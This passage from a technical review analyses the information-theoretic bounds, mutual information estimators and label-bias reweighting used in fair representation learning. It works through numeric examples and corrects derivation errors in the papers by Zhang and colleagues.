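I(ŷ;z) ≤ E[KL[q(ŷ|z) ‖ p(ŷ)]].

The right-hand side compares each person's distribution over labels with one reference distribution. It equals the true information only when the reference matches the average of those distributions.

This bound requires the exact q(ŷ|z), which the model's own network outputs. *CLUB* (2020) explains that the result might no longer be an upper bound if a second network only approximated this distribution. The same bound can't be used for I(s;ŷ), the 2022 term that directly separates the learned label from the sensitive code, because it would require q(ŷ|s). That distribution is an average over all the fair codes that occur alongside a given s, and no network in the model outputs it.

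For I(ŷ;z), an alternative from Poole and colleagues replaces the substitute marginal with an average of the known conditional distributions over a minibatch. Including each example's own distribution in the average gives a lower bound on the information in expectation, and leaving it out gives an upper bound. Suppose ŷ is certain given z and splits evenly, as the ideal label does in the running example. The lower estimate would average 0.5 bits with batches of two people and about 0.99 bits with batches of 64, against a true value of 1 bit. The upper estimate can become infinite when only one person in a batch has a particular label.

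### The loss that results

Subtracting something too large from something too small gives a result that is too small. So for any γ of zero or more,

I(ŷ;ỹ) − γI(ŷ;z) ≥ E[log p(ỹ|ŷ)] + H(ỹ) − γE[KL[q(ŷ|z) ‖ p(ŷ)]].

The reward βI(s;ỹ) gets the same lower bound as I(ŷ;ỹ), with s in place of ŷ. With the constant entropies dropped and the autoencoder's terms added, the 2023 model maximises

E[log p(x|z,s) + log p(a|s)] − KL[q(z,s|x) ‖ p(z,s)] − κ I(z;s)

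+ E[log p(ỹ|ŷ)] − γ KL[q(ŷ|z) ‖ p(ŷ)] + β E[log p(ỹ|s)],

averaged over the training examples. The independence term, κ I(z;s), still needs a separate estimate, which does not come with a guarantee of this kind.

The paper writes the last average as an average over the decoder's own predictions, but the bound requires an average over the recorded labels. Taken literally, the paper's formula would reward the decoder for being confident whether or not its predictions matched those labels.

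Apart from the constant (1 + β)H(ỹ), the second line of the loss falls short of the 2023 bottleneck objective by exactly

E[KL[q(ỹ|ŷ) ‖ p(ỹ|ŷ)]] + β E[KL[q(ỹ|s) ‖ p(ỹ|s)]] + γ KL[q(ŷ) ‖ p(ŷ)].

Training can improve the loss by improving the objective or by shrinking these gaps. The loss can therefore improve while the objective gets worse, if the gaps shrink by more than the objective worsens. When the decoders and the marginal are flexible enough to match their targets, the gaps close and the loss has the same best solution as the objective.

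Dropping H(ỹ) changes the value of the loss but not its gradients. *Tighter Bounds on the Information Bottleneck with Application to Deep Learning* (2024) subtracts from a similar loss either the label entropy or the average entropy of the classifier's predictions, whichever is smaller. This brings the loss closer to the true objective than omitting the label entropy, but no closer than always subtracting the label entropy. When the classifier's entropy is smaller, subtracting it also changes training, because the loss then rewards less confident predictions.

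### A badly chosen marginal

Suppose we fix p(ŷ) in the running example so that only 10% of learned labels should be positive. For four possible labels, each a fixed function of z, the next table compares the true information in the label with the penalty it would incur before multiplying by γ.

| Learned label | Share positive | True I(ŷ;z) | Penalty with the 10% marginal | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
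| Always negative | 0% | 0 bits | 0.15 bits | 0.15 bits |
| Qualified and privileged only | 25% | 0.81 bits | 0.94 bits | 0.13 bits |
| Ideal label y* | 50% | 1 bit | 1.74 bits | 0.74 bits |
| Always positive | 100% | 0 bits | 3.32 bits | 3.32 bits |

The two constant labels contain no information, but the penalty is over twenty times as large for the all-positive label as for the all-negative one. For deterministic labels such as these, the penalty is 0.15 bits plus 3.17 bits times the share of positives, so it depends only on that share and no longer measures compression.

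This gives the discriminatory label in the second row too high a score. With γ at 0.1, the independence weight κ must exceed about 0.36, rather than 0.17, for the ideal label to score higher.

The effect on one applicant is easy to calculate, because only the prediction and compression terms train the network for ŷ. For a fixed decoder and marginal, these terms are best when

q(ŷ = k|z) ∝ p(ŷ = k) · exp(cₖ/γ),

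where cₖ is the average of the natural logarithm of p(ỹ|ŷ = k) over the records of people with code z. The marginal acts like a prior belief about how common each label is, and a larger γ gives that belief more influence. Take a fair code that carries only qualification, a decoder fixed at 80% agreement and a γ of 0.25. With a 50% marginal, a qualified applicant gets a positive learned label with probability 97%. With the 10% marginal, that probability is 76%.

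If the marginal is learned, repeated updates correct it. The penalty is smallest when p(ŷ) equals the current average of q(ŷ|z), which in this example is 38% positive after the first round. Updating the labels and then the marginal again raises it to 48%, and further rounds move it towards 50%. Zhang and colleagues (2023) write the marginal with trainable parameters, which suggests that they learned it, but they do not give its form.

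If the marginal were fixed at 50%, the penalty would instead become 1 − H(ŷ|z) bits, which discourages confident predictions whatever share of them is positive. In the running example, this helps the ideal label, because the penalty is now a full bit for both it and the discriminatory label, and κ only has to exceed about 0.11. But it helps because half the applicants really are qualified. Fixing the marginal amounts to assuming a base rate, much as Kehrenberg and colleagues do when they choose a target rate for their decoder.

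### Deep bottlenecks and the 2022 equality

Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, used the same pair of bounds to train neural networks on the original bottleneck objective. Until then, they explain, exact solutions had been practical mainly when all the variables were discrete or all were jointly Gaussian. Their encoder compresses the input x into a Gaussian code t, and a decoder predicts the target y from t. With δ as the compression weight, training minimises

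−E[log p(y|t)] + δ KL[q(t|x) ‖ p(t)],

where p(t) is a standard Gaussian fixed in advance. The 2023 paper keeps this design but moves it one step along, from x and t to z and ŷ.

On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, this method lowered the error rate from 1.38% to 1.13%. The best results came when the KL term was between roughly 10 and 100 bits, which the paper describes as the information between images and codes. That description cannot be right at the upper end, because MNIST has 70,000 images and a code needs only about 16 bits to identify any one of them. At 100 bits, at least about 84 must come from the gap between the fixed Gaussian and the actual distribution of codes.

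Zhang and colleagues (2022) use the same device to compress the input into the two codes, but write

I(x;z,s) = KL[q(z,s|x) ‖ p(z,s)].

The correct relation, with the right-hand side averaged over x, is

E[KL[q(z,s|x) ‖ p(z,s)]] = I(x;z,s) + KL[q(z,s) ‖ p(z,s)].

The paper's derivation omits the last term, which is zero only if the whole population's codes together follow the prior exactly. The KL term is therefore an upper bound on the information, possibly a loose one. By the same counting argument as for MNIST, the true information about which person a code came from cannot exceed about 15 bits in the paper's version of Adult, which has 30,717 people, or about 12 bits in Compas, which has 5,554. Any part of a trained model's KL term above these limits is a gap between the bound and the true information.

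The cross-entropy of predicting ỹ from ŷ is larger than H(ỹ|ŷ), by the same divergence between q(ỹ|ŷ) and p(ỹ|ŷ) that separates the Barber–Agakov bound from the true information. The 2022 paper also says the two are equal. Because they aren't, its "tractable equivalent" loss differs from the original by more than a constant, contrary to the paper's claim.

These two errors are fairly harmless, because both substitutes are too high and training minimises the loss. On their own, they would make the new loss an upper bound on the old one. But the derivation also drops I(s;ŷ), which is never negative, so the new loss can fall below the old one.

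The KL term also appears in the autoencoder part of the loss, so its total weight is 1 + λ. Setting λ to zero still leaves the compression of an ordinary autoencoder.

### Bounds in other fair representation work

Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues bound the same compression term with a fixed standard Gaussian, and correctly write the bound as an inequality. Their prediction term differs because their decoder receives the sensitive attribute as well as the code. It therefore gives a lower bound on the conditional information I(t;y|a), while the 2023 decoder p(ỹ|ŷ) gives a lower bound on the unconditional information I(ŷ;ỹ).

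*Debiasing Graph Representation Learning based on Information Bottleneck* (Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2024) applies the same two bounds to people linked in a network, such as bank clients with similar payment behaviour. Because these people are not independent examples, the method has to assume that each person's code depends only on neighbours within a few links.

The direction of a bound matters most when someone wants a guarantee. Gupta, Ferber and colleagues (2021), in *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation*, prove that the information a code shares with the sensitive attribute limits the ΔDP of every classifier that uses only that code. An upper bound on I(z;a) therefore also limits ΔDP, while a lower bound would not. But the learned-marginal bound does not apply directly to I(z;a), because it would require q(z|a), the distribution of codes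 within a whole group. They instead use the identity

I(z;a) = I(z;x) − I(z;x|a),

which holds because z depends on a only through x. The first term gets the usual upper bound from a fixed prior. For the second they need a lower bound, and they get it by training a function to tell the code that belongs to an input from other codes in the same group. This avoids having to model the inputs themselves, which would make the bound only as good as the model.

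In their experiments, doubling the weight on the second term worked better, and they made this the default. This change weakens the link to the theorem, because a low training penalty no longer guarantees a low ΔDP. Even with exact values, the penalty I(z;x) − 2I(z;x|a) equals I(z;a) − I(z;x|a), which is at most I(z;a). The theorem still holds, but applying it would require a separate upper bound on I(z;a).

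### Gradients through a categorical label

A bound is only useful for training if gradients can pass through it to the encoder. For the Gaussian codes, the standard solution is the reparameterisation trick. Instead of drawing z directly, the model draws noise ε from a standard Gaussian and computes

z = μ(x) + σ(x)ε.

The randomness now comes from ε, which does not depend on the network, so z changes smoothly as training adjusts μ and σ.

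A label drawn from a categorical distribution changes in jumps as the class probabilities change. A slight increase in the probability of "qualified" usually leaves the label unchanged but occasionally flips it, so the derivative of the draw with respect to that probability is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the flips.

With only a few classes, nobody has to draw a label at all. The expected prediction score for one person is

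E[log p(ỹ|ŷ)] = Σₖ q(ŷ = k|z) · log p(ỹ|ŷ = k),

with one term for each class. The probabilities come straight out of a softmax, the function that turns a network's scores into probabilities, and they are differentiable. The KL penalty is also a finite sum. For two classes, exact gradients with respect to the label probabilities cost just two evaluations of a small decoder, and the only sampling left is that of the codes.

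*Beyond ReinMax* (2026) describes the straight-through Gumbel-softmax estimator, which is commonly used when there are too many classes to sum over. The model adds random noise from a Gumbel distribution to each class's score and picks the class with the highest total, which samples classes with the right probabilities. To compute gradients, it replaces this hard choice with a softmax of the noisy scores. A temperature controls how sharp the softmax is, and low temperatures give gradients with little bias but high variance.

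Another shortcut is to pass the probabilities to the decoder as if they were the label. This is also differentiable, but it changes the model. The decoder can respond differently to 0.63 and 0.64, so ŷ could carry more than one bit, and its exact value could encode group information.

Zhang and colleagues (2023) do not say which method they used for ŷ. Their equations define ŷ as categorical, but their model diagram shows a mean and a standard deviation computed from z, as for a Gaussian code. If the diagram is right, the reparameterisation trick also applies to ŷ, but the one-bit limit does not, and an exact sum over classes is not possible.

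## Estimating the independence term

The terms that penalize dependence on s, I(s;ŷ) and κI(z;s), are harder to bound than the prediction and compression terms because no network in the model outputs the distribution of s given z or ŷ. Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained with a loss that omits I(s;ŷ) because of an algebraic error. Both papers estimate I(z;s) with a classifier, and the estimate is not guaranteed to be either an upper or a lower bound.

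### The deleted term

The 2022 paper starts from the bottleneck loss

λI(x;z,s) + I(s;ŷ) − βI(s;ỹ) − ξI(ŷ;ỹ)

and simplifies it to

λKL[q(z,s|x) ‖ p(z,s)] + ξH(ỹ|ŷ) + βH(ỹ|s) − (ξ + β)H(ỹ).

It then drops the last part, which is a constant. To see what went wrong, expand the two rewards using the definition of mutual information:

−βI(s;ỹ) − ξI(ŷ;ỹ) = βH(ỹ|s) + ξH(ỹ|ŷ) − (β + ξ)H(ỹ).

Apart from compression, the simplified loss contains only these two terms. It is therefore the original loss with I(s;ŷ) deleted.

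The paper's appendix deletes it in two steps. It begins with a correct identity:

I(s;ŷ) = I(ŷ;ỹ) − I(ŷ;ỹ|s) + I(s;ŷ|ỹ).

The first step drops the last term, which measures how far s and ŷ depend on each other among people with the same observed label. That leaves

I(s;ŷ) = I(ŷ;ỹ) − H(ỹ|s) + H(ỹ|s,ŷ),

which the main text presents as a property of mutual information. It isn't one. In the running example, with ŷ equal to y* and s equal to a, the right-hand side is −0.12 bits, and mutual information cannot be negative. The true value is zero, because qualification is independent of group. The missing 0.12 bits are in the dropped term. Among applicants listed as qualified, all the disadvantaged ones really are qualified but only 71% of the privileged ones are, so s and ŷ are dependent once ỹ is known.

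The second step replaces

H(ỹ) + E[log (p(ỹ|ŷ) p(ỹ|s) / p(ỹ|s,ŷ))]

with zero, and the paper gives no reason. This expression equals I(s;ŷ) − I(s;ŷ|ỹ). The first step had already treated I(s;ŷ|ỹ) as zero, so the second amounts to assuming that I(s;ŷ) is zero too. The derivation assumes the independence that the term was there to enforce.

With two classes, the assumptions also conflict with the rest of the loss, which favors s and ŷ that each predict ỹ. If s and ŷ are independent both overall and among people with the same observed label, at least one of them must carry no information about ỹ. Otherwise the distributions of both would differ between the two labels, and pooling the labels would make s and ŷ dependent.

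Deleting I(s;ŷ) can change which label scores best. Suppose again that z has leaked, and compare the ideal label with the discriminatory one that is positive only for qualified privileged applicants. The discriminatory label shares 0.31 bits with the group, which the original loss penalises at full weight. Its advantage in predicting ỹ is worth at most 0.03 bits, so the ideal label scores better under the original loss at every permitted value of ξ. Under the bottleneck terms without I(s;ŷ), the discriminatory label scores better whenever ξ is above zero.

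### What the remaining penalty has to do

A reasonable reply is that the remaining penalty on I(z;s) also limits I(s;ŷ). If κ is at least 1, this penalty is at least as large as the deleted term. The 2023 objective never had an I(s;ŷ) term and relies on the I(z;s) penalty instead.

The reply works only if κ is large enough. The 2022 paper lists η, λ, ξ and β among the settings for its main results, but not κ. Zhang and colleagues (2023) set κ to 1 when they tested different values of β.

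The sensitive code also has to be complete. If s were empty, I(z;s) would be zero however much group information z held. The chain rule and the data processing inequality give the general relation:

I(ŷ;a) ≤ I(z;s) + [I(x;a) − I(s;a)].

The bracketed term is the group information in the input that is missing from s. Training reduces it by rewarding the decoder for recovering a from s, so the answer depends on η as well as κ.

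Finally, the training procedure needs a usable value for I(z;s). An estimate that is too low would let dependence through.

### The density-ratio method

Both papers take their estimate from FactorVAE, which Kim and Mnih (2018) designed in *Disentangling by Factorising* to make the dimensions of a code vary independently. FactorVAE's penalty involves q(z), the distribution of codes across the whole dataset. Evaluating q(z) even once requires a pass through all the data, because it is a mixture with one component per training example, but sampling from it only requires encoding a randomly chosen example. To get samples whose dimensions are independent, Kim and Mnih encode a batch and shuffle each dimension separately across the batch.

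With two codes, the procedure is as follows. The model encodes a batch of people and keeps each person's pair (z,s) as a "real" sample. It makes "fake" samples by combining one person's z with another person's s. A discriminator then learns to output d, the probability that a pair is real. With equal numbers of real and fake pairs, the best possible discriminator outputs

d = q(z,s) / (q(z,s) + q(z)q(s)),

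so its log-odds are

log(d / (1 − d)) = log(q(z,s) / (q(z)q(s))).

Their average over real pairs is exactly I(z;s). The encoder learns to reduce this average while the discriminator keeps adapting to the new codes.

Suppose in the running example that z encodes the discriminatory label and s encodes the group. A positive z with a privileged s makes up 25% of real pairs and 12.5% of shuffled ones, so the ideal log-odds for that pair are 1 bit. Averaging the ideal log-odds over all real pairs gives 0.31 bits, the correct mutual information between z and s.

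A trained discriminator is never ideal. Let r be its estimated ratio, d/(1 − d), and let S be the average of r over independent pairs. Its estimate is then

E[log r] = I(z;s) + log S − KL[q(z,s) ‖ q(z)q(s)r/S].

The divergence always lowers the estimate, but log S can raise or lower it. Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, prove that the estimate is a lower bound when S equals 1. They point out that logistic regression, the usual way to train such a classifier, does not optimise a lower bound. In the example above, an overconfident discriminator with log-odds all twice the ideal would give an estimate of 0.62 bits, and an underconfident one with half the ideal log-odds would give 0.16 bits.

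The other substitutions keep the loss at or below the 2023 objective, apart from constants, but subtracting an underestimate of I(z;s) can raise the loss above it. Improving the loss therefore no longer guarantees anything about the objective.

Dividing r by its average over independent pairs would make S equal to 1 and give a lower bound. But penalizing a lower bound doesn't ensure that the true value is small, since the encoder can reduce the bound by finding codes on which the discriminator performs badly.

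Gupta and colleagues found this in practice with a related technique, in which an adversary tries to predict the sensitive attribute from the code. For some published methods, a classifier trained on the finished codes could not recover the attribute. After the researchers rescaled each dimension to a standard mean and variance, a classifier no more complex than the original adversary recovered it easily. Some of these codes led to larger ΔDP than a network trained with no fairness constraint.

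### Samples drawn from the prior

The appendices of both papers describe making the fake samples by drawing z from a standard Gaussian and s from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, rather than by shuffling codes. Creager and colleagues, whose model both papers adapt, draw their independent samples from the codes' own distributions, as FactorVAE does.

With samples from the prior, an ideal discriminator estimates

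KL[q(z,s) ‖ p(z)p(s)] = I(z;s) + KL[q(z) ‖ p(z)] + KL[q(s) ‖ p(s)].

The first term on the right is the intended penalty. The other two measure how far each code's overall distribution is from its prior, which is unrelated to fairness. Suppose z is a one-dimensional Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.5 rather than the prior's 1, s matches its prior, and the two are independent. The penalty is 0.46 bits. Two codes that matched their priors but shared 0.31 bits of information would get a smaller penalty than this independent pair.

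If the penalty were zero, the codes would be independent. Above zero, the encoder can reduce the penalty by changing the shape of either code without making the codes any less dependent. Kim and Mnih describe an earlier model, the adversarial autoencoder, as using a discriminator to compare codes with a prior in this way. The ordinary autoencoder loss already contains the same divergence, so if both terms used the same prior, κ would mostly add weight to an existing penalty.

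In the 2023 paper, the encoder draws s from a Gaussian, which gives some probability to values outside the range from 0 to 1, where the uniform prior gives none. The true divergence is therefore infinite unless the model maps s into that range, a step neither paper describes. A discriminator network would still produce a finite estimate, but only because it is imperfect.

The appendices may not match what the team ran. They give the target as KL[q(z|x) ‖ p(z)], which this discriminator could not estimate because it does not take x as input. If the code shuffles pairs instead, the mismatch with the prior disappears and only the usual errors of the density-ratio method remain.

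### CLUB

*CLUB* takes its name from the contrastive log-ratio upper bound that it introduces. For the two codes, this bound is

E[log q(s|z)] over real pairs − E[log q(s|z)] over independent pairs.

This is never below I(z;s), and it equals I(z;s) only when the codes are independent. The proof requires the exact q(s|z), which is not available here. The variational version trains an auxiliary network p(s|z) to predict s from z and uses that instead. Its value is

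I(z;s) + KL[q(z)q(s) ‖ q(z)p(s|z)] − KL[q(z,s) ‖ q(z)p(s|z)].

The estimate is therefore an upper bound exactly when the last divergence is no larger than the one before it, meaning that the auxiliary network describes the real pairs at least as well as independent ones. When this condition fails, *CLUB* shows that the error is smaller than the last divergence, so the estimate from a well-trained network cannot fall far below the true value.

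Suppose z copies ỹ in the running example and s is the group, so z and s share 0.12 bits. The exact network predicts the group from z with 70% confidence, and the bound is 0.24 bits, twice the true value. A network with 55% confidence gives 0.06 bits, half the true value. Nobody can check the condition directly on real data, because the difference between the two divergences equals the gap between the estimate and I(z;s), which is unknown.

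Not all papers that use the method acknowledge this condition. *LEGO* (2025), which removes sensitive attributes from the user profiles of recommender systems, repeats the warning that the variational version can fail to be an upper bound. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) states that the bound holds for any auxiliary distribution, but the 55% example contradicts this.

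Training alternates between fitting the auxiliary network to the current codes and updating the encoder to reduce the estimate. Each encoder update also changes the true q(s|z), so the auxiliary network must be fitted again.

In the experiment closest to fair representation learning, *CLUB* splits each image into a content code and a domain code and penalises the information they share. In one task, a classifier trained on plain handwritten digits had to recognise digits from MNIST-M, a dataset for which it had no labels. Accuracy was 94.6% with a variant of CLUB that samples one independent pair per image, 88.4% with the best lower bound, and only about 76% with two other upper bounds. Being an upper bound is therefore not enough to make an estimate useful for training. Accuracy also doesn't show how much dependence remained between the codes.

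Mutual information is symmetric, but the variational CLUB estimate depends on which code the auxiliary network predicts from the other. *CLEAR* (2025), which separates the style of an input from its content, tried both directions. Predicting style from content separated the two reasonably well, but predicting content from style scored zero on the paper's measure of separation. Both directions would also be worth testing for z and s.

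*FairEnc* (2026), which describes a fairness method for detecting glaucoma from eye images, compared CLUB with its own estimator, Dict-Proxy, and reported better fairness and performance with Dict-Proxy. The comparison covered one medical task and measured the results of training rather than the accuracy of the estimates.

### A bound that uses the encoder

The upper bound that Gupta and colleagues place on I(z;a) subtracts a contrastive estimate of I(z;x|a). The estimate relies on the inequality

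I(z;x|a) ≥ E[log(exp f(z,x,a) / ((1/M) Σⱼ exp f(zⱼ,x,a)))].

Here f is a learned score for how well a code matches an input, and M is the number of codes compared, all from the same group. A bad f makes the estimate too low, but the method subtracts the estimate, so the result is still an upper bound on I(z;a).

This works because the encoder's distribution q(z|x) is known exactly and a takes only a few values, so any reasonable batch contains other people from the same group. The method does not work for I(z;s) when s is continuous, because it would need codes from other people with the same s. Using this bound therefore means replacing s in the penalty with the recorded attribute, which also removes the worry that s might be incomplete.

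The weakness of a contrastive estimate, as Song and Ermon note, is that it cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of samples compared. With 128 codes, the limit is 7 bits. If z holds 12 bits of information about each person, the bound on I(z;a) cannot fall below 5 bits, even though the true value is at most 1 bit when the attribute has two values. This may be one reason Gupta and colleagues got better results when they doubled the weight on the contrastive term.

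They scored each method on its trade-off between accuracy and ΔDP across many settings, with a maximum score of 1. On Adult, their method scored 0.307. The next best, which combines a loose upper bound with an adversary, scored 0.251, and three adversarial methods scored between 0.087 and 0.155. They measured accuracy against the recorded labels, so these results give little information about performance under label bias.

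### What a sample can reveal

Some of the difficulty comes from having only a finite sample, so better estimators cannot remove it. In *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, McAllester and Stratos (2018) prove that if a method computes a lower bound from N samples, and the bound holds with 99% confidence for every distribution, then it will almost never exceed 2 ln N + 5 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). This is because rare events can dominate the true value, and an event with probability 1/N has at least a one in four chance of not appearing among N samples.

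For the 30,717 people in Adult, the limit is about 37 bits, which hardly matters when the concern is a leak of at most 1 bit about gender. A fairness guarantee needs an upper bound, however, and the same reasoning causes more trouble there. Suppose that for one person in a million, s is an exact function of z. For continuous codes, this makes I(z;s) infinite, yet a sample the size of Adult would contain no such person 97% of the time. An upper bound valid for every distribution would therefore almost always have to be infinite. A useful bound has to rely on something known about the codes, such as the noise the encoder adds.

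Song and Ermon identify a separate problem, which is variance. Several popular estimators average the ratio r over n independent pairs. Even if r is exactly right, the variance of one of them is at least

(exp I − 1) / n,

with I in nats. For a leak of 0.31 bits and a batch of 64, this allows a standard deviation as low as 0.09 bits. For 10 bits of shared information, the standard deviation is at least 5.8 bits. The discriminator estimate in the papers by Zhang and colleagues avoids this particular average, because it uses only the log-odds of real pairs. But that average is also what would hold S at 1, so the price of the lower variance is the missing guarantee.

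Song and Ermon also tested whether mutual information estimators obey three basic rules on images. Information should be zero for independent inputs, further processing should not increase it, and two independent copies of a pair should share twice as much as one. No estimator passed every test. Those based on classifiers generally gave zero for independent inputs, but their estimates failed to double when the shared information was large. This is mildly encouraging for fair codes, which should end up close to independent, but an estimate near zero could also mean that the classifier has failed to find a dependence.

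Recent work has improved the accuracy of estimates more than their guarantees. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) adds consistency checks, confidence intervals and a correction for estimator bias. It finds that neural estimators can be reliable on high-dimensional data when a few hidden variables explain the dependence. A leak of group membership alone would meet this condition, but two codes that each describe a whole job application might share much more information.

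*Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) compares several families of estimators on synthetic data and on real images with known amounts of shared information. No family performed best in every test. Classifier-based estimators still need exponentially more samples as the shared information grows. Estimators based on diffusion models avoid that limit but require more computation. Their accuracy also depends on how well their networks have learned, so they don't provide a certified upper bound either.

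Much of this is avoidable for the learned label itself. When ŷ has two classes and the data include a, a two-by-two table of counts is enough to estimate I(ŷ;a). On the tenth of Adult that Zhang and colleagues hold out for testing, the bias from counting would be about 0.0002 bits. Even I(s;ŷ), the deleted term, would be easier to estimate than I(z;s) in this case, because a two-class label can share at most 1 bit with any other variable. The harder estimate matters most when someone passes z on to other classifiers, since a table of counts for ŷ cannot reveal group information in z that ŷ does not carry.

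## When an ideal label can be inferred from biased labels

Even if every term were estimated exactly, the learned label ŷ might not match the ideal label y*. Groups and observed labels alone are not enough to tell a biased record of similar groups from an accurate record of groups that really differ, and adding inputs may not help.

### Two worlds with identical data

The running example now includes one more feature, a test that half of each group passes. In the first world, 80% of applicants who pass and 20% of those who fail are truly qualified, regardless of group. The record then flips labels at the same 40% rates as before. In the second world, the record contains no errors.

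| Group and test result | Applicants | Listed as qualified | Truly qualified, biased record | Truly qualified, accurate record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disadvantaged, passed | 250 | 120 | 200 | 120 |
| Disadvantaged, failed | 250 | 30 | 50 | 30 |
| Privileged, passed | 250 | 220 | 200 | 220 |
| Privileged, failed | 250 | 130 | 50 | 130 |

A model in training has access only to the first three columns, which are the same in both worlds. Any loss computed from them is therefore also the same, and two training runs with the same random seed would produce the same network. But the best rule is to accept everyone who passed if the record is biased, which is right for 80% of applicants, and to accept every privileged applicant and reject every disadvantaged one if the record is accurate, which is right for 70%. Collecting more records of the same kind would not help to choose between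 these rules.

Mistakenly relying on the test when the record is accurate lowers accuracy here from 70% to 68%, while mistakenly relying on group when the record is biased lowers it from 80% to 50%. The first drop is small only because two of the listed shares, 48% and 52%, are so close to one half.

Features narrow the possibilities if the flip rate is the same for everyone with a given group and ideal label. Since 48% of the disadvantaged applicants who passed are listed as qualified, the record can't be missing more than 52% of the qualified people in that group. The group's overall listed rate is 30%, so at most 30/48, or 62.5%, of the group can be qualified. Without the features, the true share could be anything up to 100%.

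In the accurate world, people who pass the test have a 48% chance of being qualified in one group and an 88% chance in the other. A missing feature could explain this difference, which may otherwise seem suspicious. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) argues that label bias and omitted variables often cause indistinguishable problems. Its example is an Amazon hiring model that penalised CVs containing the word "women's". The usual explanation is biased hiring records, but a model could learn the same penalty from fair records if its inputs left out something relevant to the job and correlated with gender.

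Researchers found a possible case in 1,112 real applications to a master's programme, which admissions officers had scored from 4 to 20. A model trained on those scores rated applications 0.64 points lower (give or take 0.56) when the researchers altered them to look male. The difference almost disappeared in a model trained with more features, including information about past student performance. This suggests that the first model had used gender as a stand-in for missing information, and that the officers' scores were not biased.

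Held-out labels can't settle the question either, since they come from the same record. Parikh and colleagues call this the biased ruler effect. In one image segmentation experiment, they raised label corruption from 50% to 75%. The performance gap between groups, measured against the corrupted labels, fell from 11.4% to 10.0%, while the true gap rose from 5.5% to 17.0%.

Choosing between the worlds therefore takes an assumption from outside the data. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (2016) makes this point by distinguishing a construct space, which holds the unobservable qualities that a decision should depend on, from an observed space, which holds the measurements. One possible assumption, "what you see is what you get", is that the two spaces are essentially the same. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) uses an exact version of it alongside "we're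 all equal", the assumption that every group is identical in the construct space. If police are more likely to arrest one group for the same crime, arrest records will differ between groups even when reoffending does not. Both assumptions could also be false, with some of the recorded difference real and the rest due to errors.

### What the example weight corrects

The 2022 objective weights each example by 1 − p(ỹ|s), on the assumption that labels the sensitive code s predicts well are suspect. When s holds only group membership, the weight depends only on how often the record lists each group as qualified, so it is the same in both worlds. The 350 disadvantaged applicants listed as unqualified get a weight of 0.3 whether 100 of those labels are wrong or none are.

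To see what the weight does, let r be the share of a group listed as qualified, and q the chance that a particular applicant in that group is listed as qualified. A positive label has weight 1 − r and a negative one has weight r. A classifier that knows the group and fits the weighted labels accepts the applicant when

q(1 − r) > (1 − q)r,

which simplifies to q > r. The weighting replaces a cut-off of one half with the group's own average.

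In the disadvantaged group, q is 0.6p and r is 0.3, where p is the applicant's true chance of being qualified, so q > r when p > 0.5. Without weights, the cut-off was 0.83. In the privileged group, q is 0.4 + 0.6p and r is 0.7, so the cut-off moves from 0.17 to 0.5.

Both cut-offs are 0.5 because half of each group is qualified. If the flip rates do not depend on the features, q is a linear function of p, and r is the same function of the group's true qualified rate. So q exceeds r exactly when p exceeds that true rate, as long as the two flip rates add up to less than 100%. For example, if the record has no errors and 20% of a group is qualified, the weighting moves the cut-off from the correct value of 0.5 to 0.2.

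The weighting thus amounts to minimising balanced error, the average of the error rates on positive and negative examples, within each group. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) cites earlier work showing that corrupted and clean labels lead to the same best classifier by this measure, provided that corruption changes only the proportions in which the two true classes are mixed, not what members of each class look like. The weighting is therefore robust to unknown flip rates, but the classifier with the lowest balanced error is also the most accurate only when the classes are equally common.

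The weighting sometimes increases the harm. Suppose 80% of a disadvantaged group of 500 is qualified, but the record wrongly lists one in ten of those people as unqualified. It then lists 360 applicants as qualified, all correctly, and 140 as unqualified, of whom 40 are qualified. The wrong labels are now among the surprising ones, so they get a weight of 0.72, while the 360 correct positive labels get 0.28. The weights raise the p an applicant needs to be accepted from about 0.56 to 0.8.

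The Edinburgh heart attack figures show both effects. The standard test missed just over half of women's heart attacks. If those misses had been random, even a woman who was certainly having a heart attack would have had less than a 50% chance of a positive label, so a classifier with a cut-off of one half would never diagnose one in a woman. It would diagnose one in a man only if his true probability of having one was above about 0.56. The weights would bring the two cut-offs on the true probability to 0.22 and 0.21, which almost eliminates the difference between the sexes but makes the classifier much more likely to diagnose a heart attack in anyone. A hospital might want a low cut-off, but it should base it on the relative harm of missed and false diagnoses. The misses also weren't random, because the standard test missed the cases with less troponin.

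Ceccon and colleagues report that 11% of the women and 31% of the men in the Adult dataset have high incomes. If the income labels are correct, a weighted classifier given each person's sex would predict a high income for any woman whose chance of having one exceeded 11%. Zhang and colleagues (2022) weight their classifier in this way but give it only the fair code, so its cut-off would be closer to the overall rate of about 25%. They suggest that future work look for better measures of unfairness than prediction confidence.

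### Why hiding the group helps

A classifier without access to the group cannot apply separate cut-offs of 83% and 17%. Take the applicants who share a particular fair code, and let w be the fraction of them who are disadvantaged. If all of them have the same true chance p of being qualified, the chance that the record lists one of them as qualified is

w(0.6p) + (1 − w)(0.4 + 0.6p) = 0.4(1 − w) + 0.6p.

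This exceeds one half when

p > (0.1 + 0.4w) / 0.6.

The cut-off rises linearly from 17% when w is 0 to 83% when w is 1, reaching 50% when w is one half. The errors therefore cancel only if the groups are the same size and their flips are equal and opposite.

Zhang and colleagues (2022) use equal and opposite flips in their experiments, but their groups are not always the same size. Women make up 33% of their version of Adult. With 40% flips, the formula gives a cut-off of about 39%, so a group-blind classifier would accept too many people. When the protected group is Black women, who make up 6% of the dataset, the cut-off would be about 21%, close to the privileged group's own cut-off. In Compas, the protected group makes up 52% of people and the cut-off would be 51%, so hiding the group would remove nearly all of the bias without trying to infer an ideal label. These figures come from applying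 the formula to the group sizes alone.

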